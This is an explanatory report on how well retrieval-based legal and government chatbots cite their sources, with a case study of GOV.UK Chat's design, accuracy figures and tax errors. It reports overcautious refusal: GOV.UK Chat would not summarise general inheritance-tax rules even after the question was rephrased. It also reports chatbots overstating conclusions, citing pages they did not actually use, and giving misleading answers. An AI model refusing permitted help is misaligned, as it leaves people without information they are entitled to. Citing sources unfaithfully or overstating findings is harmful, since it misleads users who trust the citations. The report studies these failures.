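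In other tests, better source material also reduced errors without eliminating them. Hu and colleagues had people check answers from seven older models, and the share of contradicted claims fell from 25% without documents to 13% with search results of mixed quality and 6% with accurate text. Each condition used different questions, so the documents may not account for the whole drop. In *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), replacing one embedding model with another changed the hallucination rate by 4.5 points on average, close to the largest effect that Zhao and colleagues found. *Legal RAG Bench* concludes that the choice of embedding model matters most for overall performance, and that as search improves, the remaining errors increasingly come from the model that writes the answer.

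### Lay people and lawyers

The search method mattered much more in the Canadian test than in the GDPR test. BM25's top ten results included on average 19% of the documents the annotators had used, while the best semantic system found 46%. That system searches in several rounds, drafting an answer each time and using the draft to improve the next search. The gap between methods may be wider than on the GDPR partly because many of the Canadian questions imitate how lay people describe their problems, in words that a judgment would not use.

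Half of the questions in each batch are phrased like a lay person's and half like a legal professional's. Basic semantic search always ranked relevant cases better for the professional versions. Repeated searching and re-ranking narrowed the gap, probably because the draft answers translated everyday language into legal terms. The final answers differed little. Gemini's claims were supported more often on professional questions and Gemma's on lay ones, by about four points in each case.

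In Das and colleagues' results, the systems gave fewer flawed answers to citizens' questions than to legal experts' in 12 of 16 comparisons, although the paper concludes that questions from non-experts are particularly difficult. The main exceptions were Llama and Mixtral with BM25 on the civil code, where the rates of flawed answers were 80% and 71% for citizens, against 26% and 20% for experts. BM25 with GPT-5, also on the civil code, had a rate of 2.9% for citizens and 11.7% for experts.

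GPT-4, not citizens, wrote these questions, and the expert then decided what sort of person would ask each one. The questions assigned to citizens are mostly simple, clearly worded requests for facts about rights and duties. Neither benchmark tests whether an assistant asks for details that a real tenant or employee might leave out.

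## Whether cited sources support the answers they are attached to

In the tests by Das and colleagues, a claim passed if any retrieved passage supported it. Users see only the sources that an answer cites, and they need each cited passage to support the sentence it follows. Developers can try to enforce this in several ways, from an instruction in the prompt to a separate program that checks the finished answer.

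### Four ways to enforce citation

The simplest way to get citations is to number the retrieved passages and instruct the model in the prompt to put the right number after each statement. This makes citations likely, but the model can still leave numbers out or attach the wrong ones. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, instructed 14 models to write research reports in a fixed citation format. Eleven produced valid citations for 83 to 100% of queries, and the other three, all open-weight, did so for 17 to 40%.

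The software can also reject any identifier that does not belong to a passage it has just retrieved. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, built an assistant for Bangladeshi labour law on this principle. Its agents are language models with separate roles, and those that argue for the worker and the employer have no search tool, so they can cite only passages already in a shared file. This guarantees that every cited source exists and that the agent had access to it, but a citation can still be misgrounded, as when the GOV.UK page on Ruth's deposit is cited for a deadline that starts when she moves out.

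A stricter rule requires a verbatim quotation with each claim. The software searches the cited passage for the exact words, ignoring differences in spacing, and rejects the claim if it cannot find them. This check would have caught the three invented quotations in *Farris* if the software had the text of the cited sources. It guarantees only that the words are in the source. An exact quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim, or it can leave out a condition, for instance by stopping after "within 10 days" and omitting the requirement that both sides agree the amount.

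The fourth method checks whether each cited passage implies the claim it is attached to, a relation researchers call entailment. After the model writes its answer, a second program splits it into claims and tests each one against its cited passage. If a claim fails, the assistant can delete it, rewrite it or refuse to answer. Deleting a claim takes little work, but if the claim contained an exception, the remaining answer may mislead. A rewritten claim needs another check. Refusing avoids the error but leaves the user without an answer.

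This method is only as reliable as the checker. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unsupported, and the checker catches 8 of them but also flags 9 of the 90 sound claims. Deleting everything it flags leaves 83 claims, 2 of them unsupported, so the share of unsupported claims falls from 10% to 2.4%. But it also deletes nine sound claims, one of which may have been the exception that Ruth needed.

### How often the cited source supports the text

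The first large measurement came from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, which all searched the web and wrote answers with citations. Thirty-four people then compared the answers with the cited pages, using two measures:

- citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ all sentences that state something about the world
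- citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

An answer of ten sentences with one accurate citation has perfect precision but a recall of only 10%.

On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. YouChat rarely cited anything, and without it average recall was 65%. Liu and colleagues also found that raters tended to find the engines with the most accurate citations least useful, with a correlation of −0.96. The four engines' average scores alone give the same correlation, so it rests on only four data points. Still, Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute Bing Chat's precision, the highest of the four, to its copying closely from web pages, even when the copied text did not answer the question.

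*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent. The researchers collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to models from the same four companies. They used language models to split the answers into claims and check them against the cited pages and the other search results.

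The citation placed right after a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases, though it is unclear whether this is a share of all claims or only of those with some support. Between 14 and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite, so the user has no way to find the source. At least 15 to 20% had no support in any of the returned pages. These claims scored lowest for factual accuracy, at 2.84 out of 5 for ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation. Only 1 to 2% of citations had invented web addresses.

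We can't conclude from these studies that citations have got worse since 2023, because Liu and colleagues marked whole sentences by hand, while Amani and colleagues used fairly small models to mark individual claims. Some web pages may also have changed between the conversation and the check.

Onweller and colleagues tested harder tasks, in which a model searches many times and writes a long report. For each citation they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the text. Five of their models show the range among those that cited reliably:

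| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would usually find nothing wrong, even when the page lacks the fact it is cited for.

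The exact percentages are less certain. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 queries, but the success rates they report fit 30 queries per model and cannot come from 130. Their software also assigned each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been meant to support. This method could explain part of the gap between their results and those of an earlier benchmark of research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy in that benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

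More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that a model with more material to combine mixes up which facts came from which source. Tools that search one curated collection a few times may have less of this problem than agents that spend hours on a legal question.

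Even if every citation supports its sentence, a report's conclusion can be stronger than its sources taken together. For example, a report might cite one appeal court for a rule and present the rule as settled, although another decision cited in the report goes the other way. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. To measure it, they had one agent search the cited documents for support for each main conclusion, and another search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5.

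Seven systems answered four sets of research questions, and on every set at least 22% of each system's conclusions were materially overstated (a score of 3 or more). The share was 25 to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates cover only conclusions, which are easier to overstate than single facts, and the questions were not specifically about law. But legal research often requires drawing conclusions from sources that disagree, and a checker that compares one claim with one passage would miss overstatement in those conclusions.

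### Whether the source shaped the answer

Even a citation that supports its sentence may be unfaithful, because the model may have answered from memory and then picked a page that matched. This makes no difference to Ruth as long as the answer is right. But if the government changed the 10 days to 14, an assistant that reads the page would give the new figure once the page was updated, while one that answers from memory would keep giving the old figure and cite the updated page for it.

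In a court, citation faithfulness can also be a legal requirement. Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues (2025), in *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures*, explain that Japanese judges in civil cases must decide on the claims and evidence the parties submit, with only limited use of private knowledge. They therefore want an assistant for medical lawsuits to draw every statement from approved sources that both parties can see, and none from the model's training. The sources must also reflect medical knowledge at the right date, because judges assess negligence by what was known at the time of the treatment, but assess whether the treatment caused the harm by the latest knowledge when the hearings close. Ishihara and colleagues have so far published only these requirements and have not run an experiment, so it is unknown how many questions such an assistant would leave unanswered.

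Citations cannot be faithful, in the sense of showing where an answer came from, if the software writes the answer first and looks for sources afterwards, as Magesh and colleagues suspected Westlaw's assistant of doing. When a model writes the answer and its citations together, readers can't tell from the text alone whether the source influenced the answer. Researchers have to test this by intervening, such as by removing the source, and seeing what changes.

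One way to test whether an answer depends on its cited source is to edit the source. A tester could give Ruth's assistant a copy of the GOV.UK page with the 10 days changed to 12. If the answer changes to 12, the assistant used the page. If it still answers 10 and cites the edited page, the figure came from somewhere else. The tester would need to repeat this with many facts, since a model might use most of a page but ignore an edit that looks implausible.

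Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, asked Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, general-knowledge questions and gave it five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document that did not otherwise support it, and asked the question again. If the model cites the altered document for the same phrase, it is probably matching words instead of recording where it found the answer.

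The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had chosen the document at random. The rate was 55% when the model had earlier cited the document for something else, and 57% when it had judged the document relevant but not cited it. These rates cover only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure comes from the most misleading test condition and does not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

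The experiment also does not show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken an answer from the right passage and then cited the wrong one. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, in a compressed version.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question twice, once with a sentence that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied selected internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation or to end the sentence.

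Many parts of the model contributed to the decision to cite. Some of the most important were early signals that marked a name, such as Uganda, as appearing in both the document and the question. The model's internal state when it gave the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that the decision relies on shallow matching and may run partly in parallel with answering. When they strengthened the relevant parts by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had missed. Weakening a similar set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

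This is good evidence about how one small model handles one-sentence documents. But the irrelevant sentences were about other things, so even a model able to check more carefully could solve the task by matching names. A legal test would need documents that name the right statute but state the wrong rule. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model formed its answers, so they cannot say how separate the two processes are.

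### Checking answers before release

Some recent systems check each answer and withhold what fails. Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, built one that tests every sentence, rewrites the answer once if something fails, and refuses if the second version fails too. They tried it on housing law, the privacy policies of companies, and contracts:

| | Housing law | Privacy policies | Contracts |
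|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Answerable questions refused | 1.8% | 18.7% | 56% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 3.6% | 23.5% | 8% |
| Answer accuracy | 98.3% | 68.5% | 54% |

The researchers chose the system's settings using the housing questions, so the other two columns better indicate how it would perform elsewhere. The percentages for contracts are consistent with 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable questions. If that was the split, the system refused 14 of the answerable ones. The search found the relevant text every time, so poor retrieval did not cause these refusals. Contracts were an unusually hard test because the task was to find particular clauses, while the system was designed to answer ordinary questions. On privacy policies, the marking also penalised short answers that did not match the long passages chosen by experts.

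Barua and colleagues report no hallucinations on housing law, but they used their system's own check to identify them. A sentence passed if it cited a retrieved passage and shared at least 10% of its words with it, or if the two had a similarity score of at least 0.40. A ten-word sentence therefore needed to share only one word with its source. "Your landlord must return your deposit within 10 days of you moving out" would pass easily with the GOV.UK page as its source, although the page counts the 10 days from when landlord and tenant agree how much will be returned.

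Reported accuracy on housing law also fell from 98.3% to 8.7% without the check. This drop is hard to reconcile with the reported finding that the system rewrote only 0.9% of answers when the check was on. If nearly every first draft passed, removing the check should have changed very few answers, so something else probably differed between the two runs. Most of the figures for the rejected settings also fit a set of 65 questions, not 150, while the figures for the chosen setting do not fit a set of 65. The comparisons may therefore not use the same questions.

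Faria and colleagues tested LabourCrew on 500 questions in Bangla about a single statute, the Bangladesh Labour Act. The share of unsupported claims was 6.4% when the arguing agents could run their own searches and 1.2% when they could cite only passages in the shared file. Part of this improvement comes from how support is defined, because the system cannot verify a claim that cites a passage outside the file, even if the passage supports it.

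LabourCrew then gives each claim a trust score:

trust = 0.35 × valid identifiers + 0.25 × exact quotations + 0.20 × retrieval score + 0.20 × the agent's own confidence

Each term in the score ranges from 0 to 1, and none measures whether the quoted words imply the claim. A claim with a valid identifier, an exact but irrelevant quotation, a retrieval score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.94.

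The system dropped 12.4% of claims and still answered 99% of questions. This looks like a much smaller loss than in the contract test, but a question counted as answered if at least one claim remained, and the dropped claims could have included a condition or an exception. The researchers wrote every question from the Act, so the test cannot show whether LabourCrew refuses questions that the Act does not settle.

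### A statistical limit on errors

LabourCrew accepts a claim only if its trust score reaches a threshold. Faria and colleagues set the threshold using conformal risk control, aiming to keep the false-accept rate, the rate at which unfaithful claims get through, to 10% or less. The rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a language model decided directly which claims to accept.

The method works from examples that a person has marked. A reviewer labels a set of claims as faithful or unfaithful, and the software counts how many unfaithful ones would get through at each possible threshold. It then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

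(unfaithful claims accepted + 1) ÷ (claims labelled + 1) ≤ 10%

With 99 labelled claims, the system may accept at most 9 unfaithful ones. The rule adds 1 to the number of accepted mistakes, as if the next, unseen claim were also one, to leave a margin for the limited number of examples. If no threshold satisfies the rule, the system rejects every claim.

This guarantees that, on average, no more than 10% of future claims will be both unfaithful and accepted. The guarantee holds however good or bad the trust score is, but with a poor score the system has to reject more claims. The 10% is a share of all the claims checked, including those the user never sees. If the system released only half of its claims, up to 20% of the released ones could be unfaithful. As with other claim-level rates, the share of answers with at least one unfaithful claim can be higher still.

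The guarantee requires the labelled claims and the future ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A random sample of last month's questions meets this condition if next month's are of the same kind. The condition fails if the law changes, if a new group of people starts using the service, or if the developers calibrated the system on neat questions written from the statute and the public asks messy ones. Even when the condition holds, the 10% limit applies to the average error rate, so the rate on complicated questions can be higher if the rate on easy questions is low enough to offset it.

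Faria and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this condition without verifying it. They took their calibration claims from some of the 500 questions used for their main results, so the test may not have been fully separate from the calibration. The test also does not show that the limit would hold for workers who describe a dispute in their own words.

### What readers do with citations

How useful citations are also depends on whether someone checks them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted an answer more when it had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed problems, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check its citations.

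In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), some answers came with invalid references. The researchers found no evidence that participants noticed, since they trusted the first answer about as much whether or not it contained invalid links. The researchers had expected them to notice because participants who saw references spent more time on their first task and clicked more. Trust in an answer explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time spent or clicks. Someone with her own deposit at stake might check more carefully, though she may also find the source harder to understand than a lawyer would.

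A link to the right page, such as those GOV.UK Chat provides, may not protect an operator when the answer is wrong. A Canadian tribunal rejected a version of that defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, which stated that the airline did not give the reduction for travel already taken. Moffatt flew at full price and applied afterwards, but did not get the reduction.

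Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, or know that the page with the correct rule was more reliable than the chatbot. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot is not known to have used RAG.

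## GOV.UK Chat: answers drawn only from government guidance

GOV.UK Chat answers only from guidance on the British government's website. Unlike Air Canada, which never explained how its chatbot worked, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which built GOV.UK Chat, has described its design and reported its accuracy. However, GDS has not released the test questions, the answers or the marks. The main outside evidence is a small number of tax questions that critics put to the service around its launch in May 2026.

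### From prototype to app

GDS built the first version in July 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. According to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the system retrieved whole pages and could not answer some questions because the relevant page was too long. After internal trials and a test with a dozen people, GDS invited 1,000 users to try it. Experts who checked a sample of answers found them less accurate than GOV.UK requires. The system also hallucinated a few times, presenting false information as fact, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

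Two larger pilots followed. In the first, which began in 2024, 30 business-support pages on the GOV.UK website linked to a version that used GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. The second ran in the GOV.UK app in October 2025 and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the figures below come from GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

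| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Model | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |

GDS opened the service to all app users on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, and officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so roughly one in 70 had tried the chatbot.

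### What each part of the system is for

The first safeguard is the choice of pages. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and GDS uses metadata such as document type to exclude those that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot. About 100,000 were left in October 2025, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. At the launch, the government put the number at 80,000. Each page is re-indexed when a department changes it, which reduces the risk of answering from an old copy.

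The filter also leaves out HM Revenue and Customs' manuals, the detailed guidance the tax authority writes for its own staff. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, therefore warns in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that the service may not suit complex tax questions. The collection is still far broader than one built for a single area of law. At that scale GDS cannot correct individual answers by hand, so it looks for changes that improve answers generally. GDS also acknowledges in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that it depends on other departments to keep their pages accurate.

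Splitting pages at their headings addresses the problem of long pages in the 2023 prototype. It produced about 700,000 chunks, or seven per page. The model receives each chunk with a description of its page and the headings above it, which give context for details such as deadlines and sums of money. But a rule and its exception may be in different chunks or on different pages. If the search finds only the rule, the model can accurately summarise what it received and leave out the exception.

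Semantic search copes with differences in wording, and re-ranking by document type keeps old or marginal pages from displacing current guidance. GDS has also tried adding keyword search and using a second model to re-rank the results, and it says it is still actively developing retrieval.

A language model sorts incoming messages and chooses from a set of response strategies, so that it does not give a confident ruling when someone asks for personal advice. It can also respond with a clarifying question, an option GDS added after the website pilot, in which some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question.

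GDS instructs the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and to ignore its training data, but the model may not always comply. When a reader asked how the 2023 prototype kept to GOV.UK content, GDS's lead data scientist replied that the instructions had made it rely "mainly" on the retrieved pages.

The model receives the chunks and returns its answer in a fixed, structured format. GDS says this format makes the model cite the content it uses and prevents invented links. The developer documentation, *govuk-chat*, defines a source as a chunk that supported an answer. A chunk can meet this definition without supporting every claim in the answer, and GDS does not report in its published accounts how often chunks support every claim.

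When the guidance covers only part of a question, GOV.UK Chat answers only that part, rather than inventing the rest or refusing to answer. This works only if the model detects that something is missing, which is difficult when the retrieved text appears to answer the whole question.

The remaining safeguards are checks before and after the model writes its answer. The first rejects questions containing phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers, and blocks inappropriate requests. The second sends the finished answer to a language model for review. *Output guardrails* (2024), a record of the developers' decision, explains that testers who tried to make the system misbehave had exposed problems that better instructions seemed unable to fix. The developers considered a separate model call for each rule, which would be easier to inspect and adjust but slower and more expensive than a single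 call for all the rules.

During the two pilots, the safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the system into giving a harmful or inappropriate response. This is good evidence of safety but little evidence of accuracy. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the final check should catch, and DSIT adds professional advice, tone and quality. Neither description mentions comparing each claim with its cited passage, so a polite, well-written answer that misstates a tax rule could pass.

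### What the 90% accuracy figure means

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, so the share of inaccurate answers fell from 24% to 10%. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of content published on GOV.UK. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. The Stanford researchers who tested Lexis and Westlaw would have passed such an answer if everything in it was true, so GDS's standard is stricter in this respect.

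GDS assesses facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeated an outdated page could still count as accurate. In its development work, GDS treats groundedness, factual accuracy and completeness as separate criteria, but the published 90% is a single figure, so it does not show how many of the failed answers were false and how many were only incomplete.

The service answered 88% of in-scope questions. If 90% of those answers were accurate, then out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 received an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 no answer.

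GDS does not state whether the two rates cover the same questions. The 90% is more likely to be a share of the answers given, as the calculation requires, than of all in-scope questions, because only 88% of those received an answer. It could still come from a different set of questions. Both figures could plausibly come from the 1,338 in-scope questions that GDS reviewed after the app pilot, in which case 79% is about right. How GDS counts partial answers and clarifying questions could still change the result.

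Those 1,338 questions are also only half of the 2,670 that people asked in the app. GDS does not explain whether the rest were out of scope or whether it did not review them. If they were all out of scope, the service answered only about 44% of what people typed. Some may have been greetings or tests of the system, but others would have come from people who needed help it could not give.

GDS credits both its own data scientists and better models for the improvement in accuracy, but it has not published anything that separates their effects. Between the prototype and the app pilot, it replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o and then with Claude. It also changed the embedding model and how it split pages and handled questions. To isolate the effect of the model, GDS would have to run an older model in the current system on the same questions.

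A better model could account for much of the gain. On Das and colleagues' original benchmark questions, replacing Llama with GPT-5 while keeping keyword search made flawed answers much less common for questions about the civil code and somewhat less common for those about the GDPR.

The rise from 76% to 90% does not measure the benefit of retrieval either, because even the first prototype retrieved GOV.UK pages.

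Users did not become clearly more satisfied either. In the 2023 survey of 157 people, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. After the app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%. GDS lists 45 survey responses for that pilot, and the percentages match 33 and 29 responses. With so few responses, the 73% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. Users may also care about speed or convenience as much as accuracy, and they cannot always tell when an answer is wrong.

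### The claim to beat consumer assistants

GDS also claims that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. It does not name the assistants, give their scores or say whether they could search the web. Majithia and colleagues did not include GOV.UK Chat in CitizenQuery-UK, so their results cannot show whether the claim is true.

The claim is plausible because the service does not have to choose between official guidance and other websites. But the marking could also favour the service, because GDS instructs its model to write in GOV.UK's style. An assistant without that instruction might fail to meet GOV.UK's publishing standards even when its facts are right. A fair test would give each assistant the same questions and have people mark the factual content without knowing which assistant produced it.

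The government has described its other comparisons inconsistently. DSIT's October 2025 record describes the service as "beating industry standards", while GDS's March 2026 post describes its scores as in line with industry benchmarks. Neither names a benchmark. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the government assessed the service through user testing and "independent evaluation", but did not identify the evaluator. The government's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards, which is a different task from checking whether answers about tax or benefits are right.

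### A pay rise and the childcare limit

Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, tested GOV.UK Chat and told The Times that some of its answers on tax were misleading. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, reports that Neidle's examples concerned capital gains tax and Tax-Free Childcare, a scheme that helps parents pay for childcare.

Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes the childcare exchange. GOV.UK Chat was asked how a £1,000 rise in an income of £99,000 would affect someone's eligibility. It reportedly replied that the person would stay eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

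Parents lose eligibility for the scheme if they expect an adjusted net income of more than £100,000 in the tax year. Adjusted net income is taxable income after certain deductions, such as some pension contributions and gifts to charity. The limit applies to each person rather than to the household, as a Treasury minister explained in *Childcare* (Murray, 2025). Two parents who each earn £99,000 are therefore both below it.

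The new income would be exactly £100,000, which is not over the limit, so the conclusion may have been right if the figures in the question were for adjusted net income. But another £1 of income would end the person's eligibility, and £50 of taxable bank interest could do so without a further pay rise. A larger pension contribution could keep the person eligible. The answer should have given the limit and explained which income counts.

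If the reported wording is accurate, the answer omitted the scheme's income limit. It was also false if the full version denied that the scheme has one. GOV.UK's guidance on the scheme includes the limit, so the source was not missing.

### A house for a sister

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) put a series of common tax questions to the service in May 2026. One was whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the service replied that none would be due.

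Someone who gives a house to a sibling is generally treated for tax purposes as having disposed of it at its market value, even though no money changes hands. Suppose the owner bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000. The gain is £100,000 before any costs, reliefs or allowances, and the owner may have to pay tax on it. If the house had always been the owner's main home, a relief would usually cover the gain. So the reply would be right for some people, but the question did not contain enough information to justify it.

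The answer gave the wrong general rule, which is worse than leaving out a detail. The exclusion of the tax manuals does not explain the error, since GOV.UK's ordinary guidance covers capital gains tax on gifts. The search may have failed to find that guidance, or the model may have misread a related rule, such as the one that usually exempts gifts between spouses. A misreading seems somewhat more likely, because the service is supposed to give only a partial answer when it lacks the relevant text. Only the record of what the service retrieved could settle this.

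### A pension and a heating payment

LITRG also told the service about a £33,000 pension and asked whether the Winter Fuel Payment had to be returned. The answer began with a clear no. But the government recovers the payment from people whose total taxable income is over £35,000, and a pension may be only part of that income. Someone with a £33,000 pension and £2,500 of taxable profit from renting out a room has an income of £35,500 and would have to repay it.

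The answer went on to suggest checking whether the person's income was over the threshold, and it linked to the correct guidance, so the system had found the right source. But the answer left this condition out of its first sentence, where it was most needed, and anyone who stopped reading there would have missed it. LITRG considered this a real risk.

Clarifying questions might have prevented this error and the childcare one. GDS introduced them for ambiguous questions, but these two were clearly worded and left out a fact the answer depended on, which can be harder for a model to detect than vague wording. Asking about someone's income would also bring the service closer to personal advice, which it isn't supposed to give. A conditional answer avoids the problem: "No, as long as your total taxable income is £35,000 or less."

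LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to complete a tax return. The service correctly explained that the amount was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income. It added that other circumstances might still require a return, and explained how people pay the tax without one. LITRG judged the answer comprehensive and useful.

### Refusals and a landlord's missing rules

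Which? also found omissions. When asked about tax for a new landlord, GOV.UK Chat explained that the first £1,000 of rent is tax-free and gave the reporting limits and the registration deadline, but it did not explain that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. A landlord with £12,000 of rent and £4,000 of allowable expenses has a taxable profit of £8,000 after deducting the expenses, or £11,000 with the allowance. If the landlord wrongly used both, they would report £7,000.

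The answer also left out the limits on deducting mortgage interest and the new Making Tax Digital rules, which require landlords and self-employed people above an income threshold to keep digital records and send regular updates. When Which? asked about Making Tax Digital directly, it received a detailed answer with the thresholds and dates. The guidance was therefore in the collection and the search could find it, but a new landlord is less likely to know to ask about it.

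Which? asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce the inheritance tax on an estate, but the service refused to help, even when Which? rephrased the question. It gave replies such as "I cannot give advice". On the third attempt, it displayed a message that the response had not met its content guidelines, possibly because the response was unclear or misleading or amounted to professional advice.

The refusal is partly justified, because choosing how to reduce a tax bill depends on personal circumstances. But GOV.UK also publishes general rules on gifts and exemptions, which the service could have summarised without recommending any of them. The published answer rate does not show how often such refusals happen, because questions classed as requests for advice may count as out of scope.

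Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat has no translation feature because the government cannot yet guarantee accurate translations. Leaving it out avoids translation errors but makes the service less useful to people who do not read English well.

### How much the outside tests prove

DSIT disputed Neidle's criticism, telling National Technology News that the service had responded appropriately to his questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). On childcare, the department may have meant that the person would still be eligible at exactly £100,000. That would justify the chatbot's conclusion, but not its failure to mention the limit.

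These tests were too small to establish an error rate, and they were mostly about tax. LITRG found the service less accurate than GDS had reported, but cautioned that its sample was much smaller and covered only one subject. If 90% of answers are accurate, someone who asks 30 questions should expect about three inaccurate answers, so a few published failures are consistent with GDS's figure. The testers may also have chosen questions they expected to be difficult.

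Tax still matters more than most subjects because it was one of the three in highest demand after the soft launch, along with benefits and driving and transport. GDS has published no accuracy figures by topic. An average accuracy of 90% could include a much lower rate for questions that depend on income thresholds, offset by a higher rate for simple questions about how to apply for something.

GDS reported that performance between the soft launch and the official launch matched the pilot's. An 88% answer rate and a 10% error rate would mean about 1,300 inaccurate answers if all 15,000 questions from those seven weeks were in scope, or about 660 if only half were. Many of these would have been incomplete answers that did no harm, but GDS does not publish how serious the errors were.

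Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the service was "much more accurate than the human context", according to Public Sector Network. GDS's published results contain no comparison with helpline staff. An adviser who heard the winter-fuel question could ask whether the caller had other income, so a fair comparison would include follow-up questions as well as the first reply. It would also have to count callers who give up before reaching anyone.

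A person who relies on a wrong answer may also bear the cost. Which? explains that taxpayers remain responsible for paying the right amount, and that HM Revenue and Customs may be bound by its own wrong advice only if the taxpayer relied on it reasonably and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. GOV.UK Chat repeatedly tells users to check its answers and links to the guidance, so Which? considers it unlikely that a chatbot error would overturn a penalty. The links make answers easier to check, so they may also make it harder to excuse a user who did not do so.

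### Speed, later changes and the website

The average answer took 10.7 seconds, which GDS considers acceptable but slower than it would like. In tests with simulated response times, people were more satisfied when answers came faster. Part of the delay comes from more powerful models, which GDS found slower than earlier versions. The final check also adds to the wait, because users see nothing until the answer has passed it.

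GDS is considering streaming, which would show the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest. Users liked this in tests, but GDS would have to redesign the current check, which needs the whole answer. Streaming would also show the first sentence alone for a few seconds, and for the winter-fuel question that sentence was an unconditional no. Adding a check of each claim against its source would probably slow answers down but might catch errors like the one about the gifted house.

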